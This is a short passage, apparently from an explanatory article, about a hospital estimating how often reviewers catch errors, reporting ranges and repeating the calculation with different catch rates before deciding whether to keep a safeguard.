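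Using a rough curve is better than assuming, without saying so, that reviewers catch every error, as long as the hospital reports the range and the test conditions. Tuegel recommends repeating the calculation with different values for uncertain inputs, as Chohlas-Wood did with the catch rate. If the hospital would keep a safeguard at a 10% catch rate but drop it at 60%, it should keep the safeguard until it has better data.
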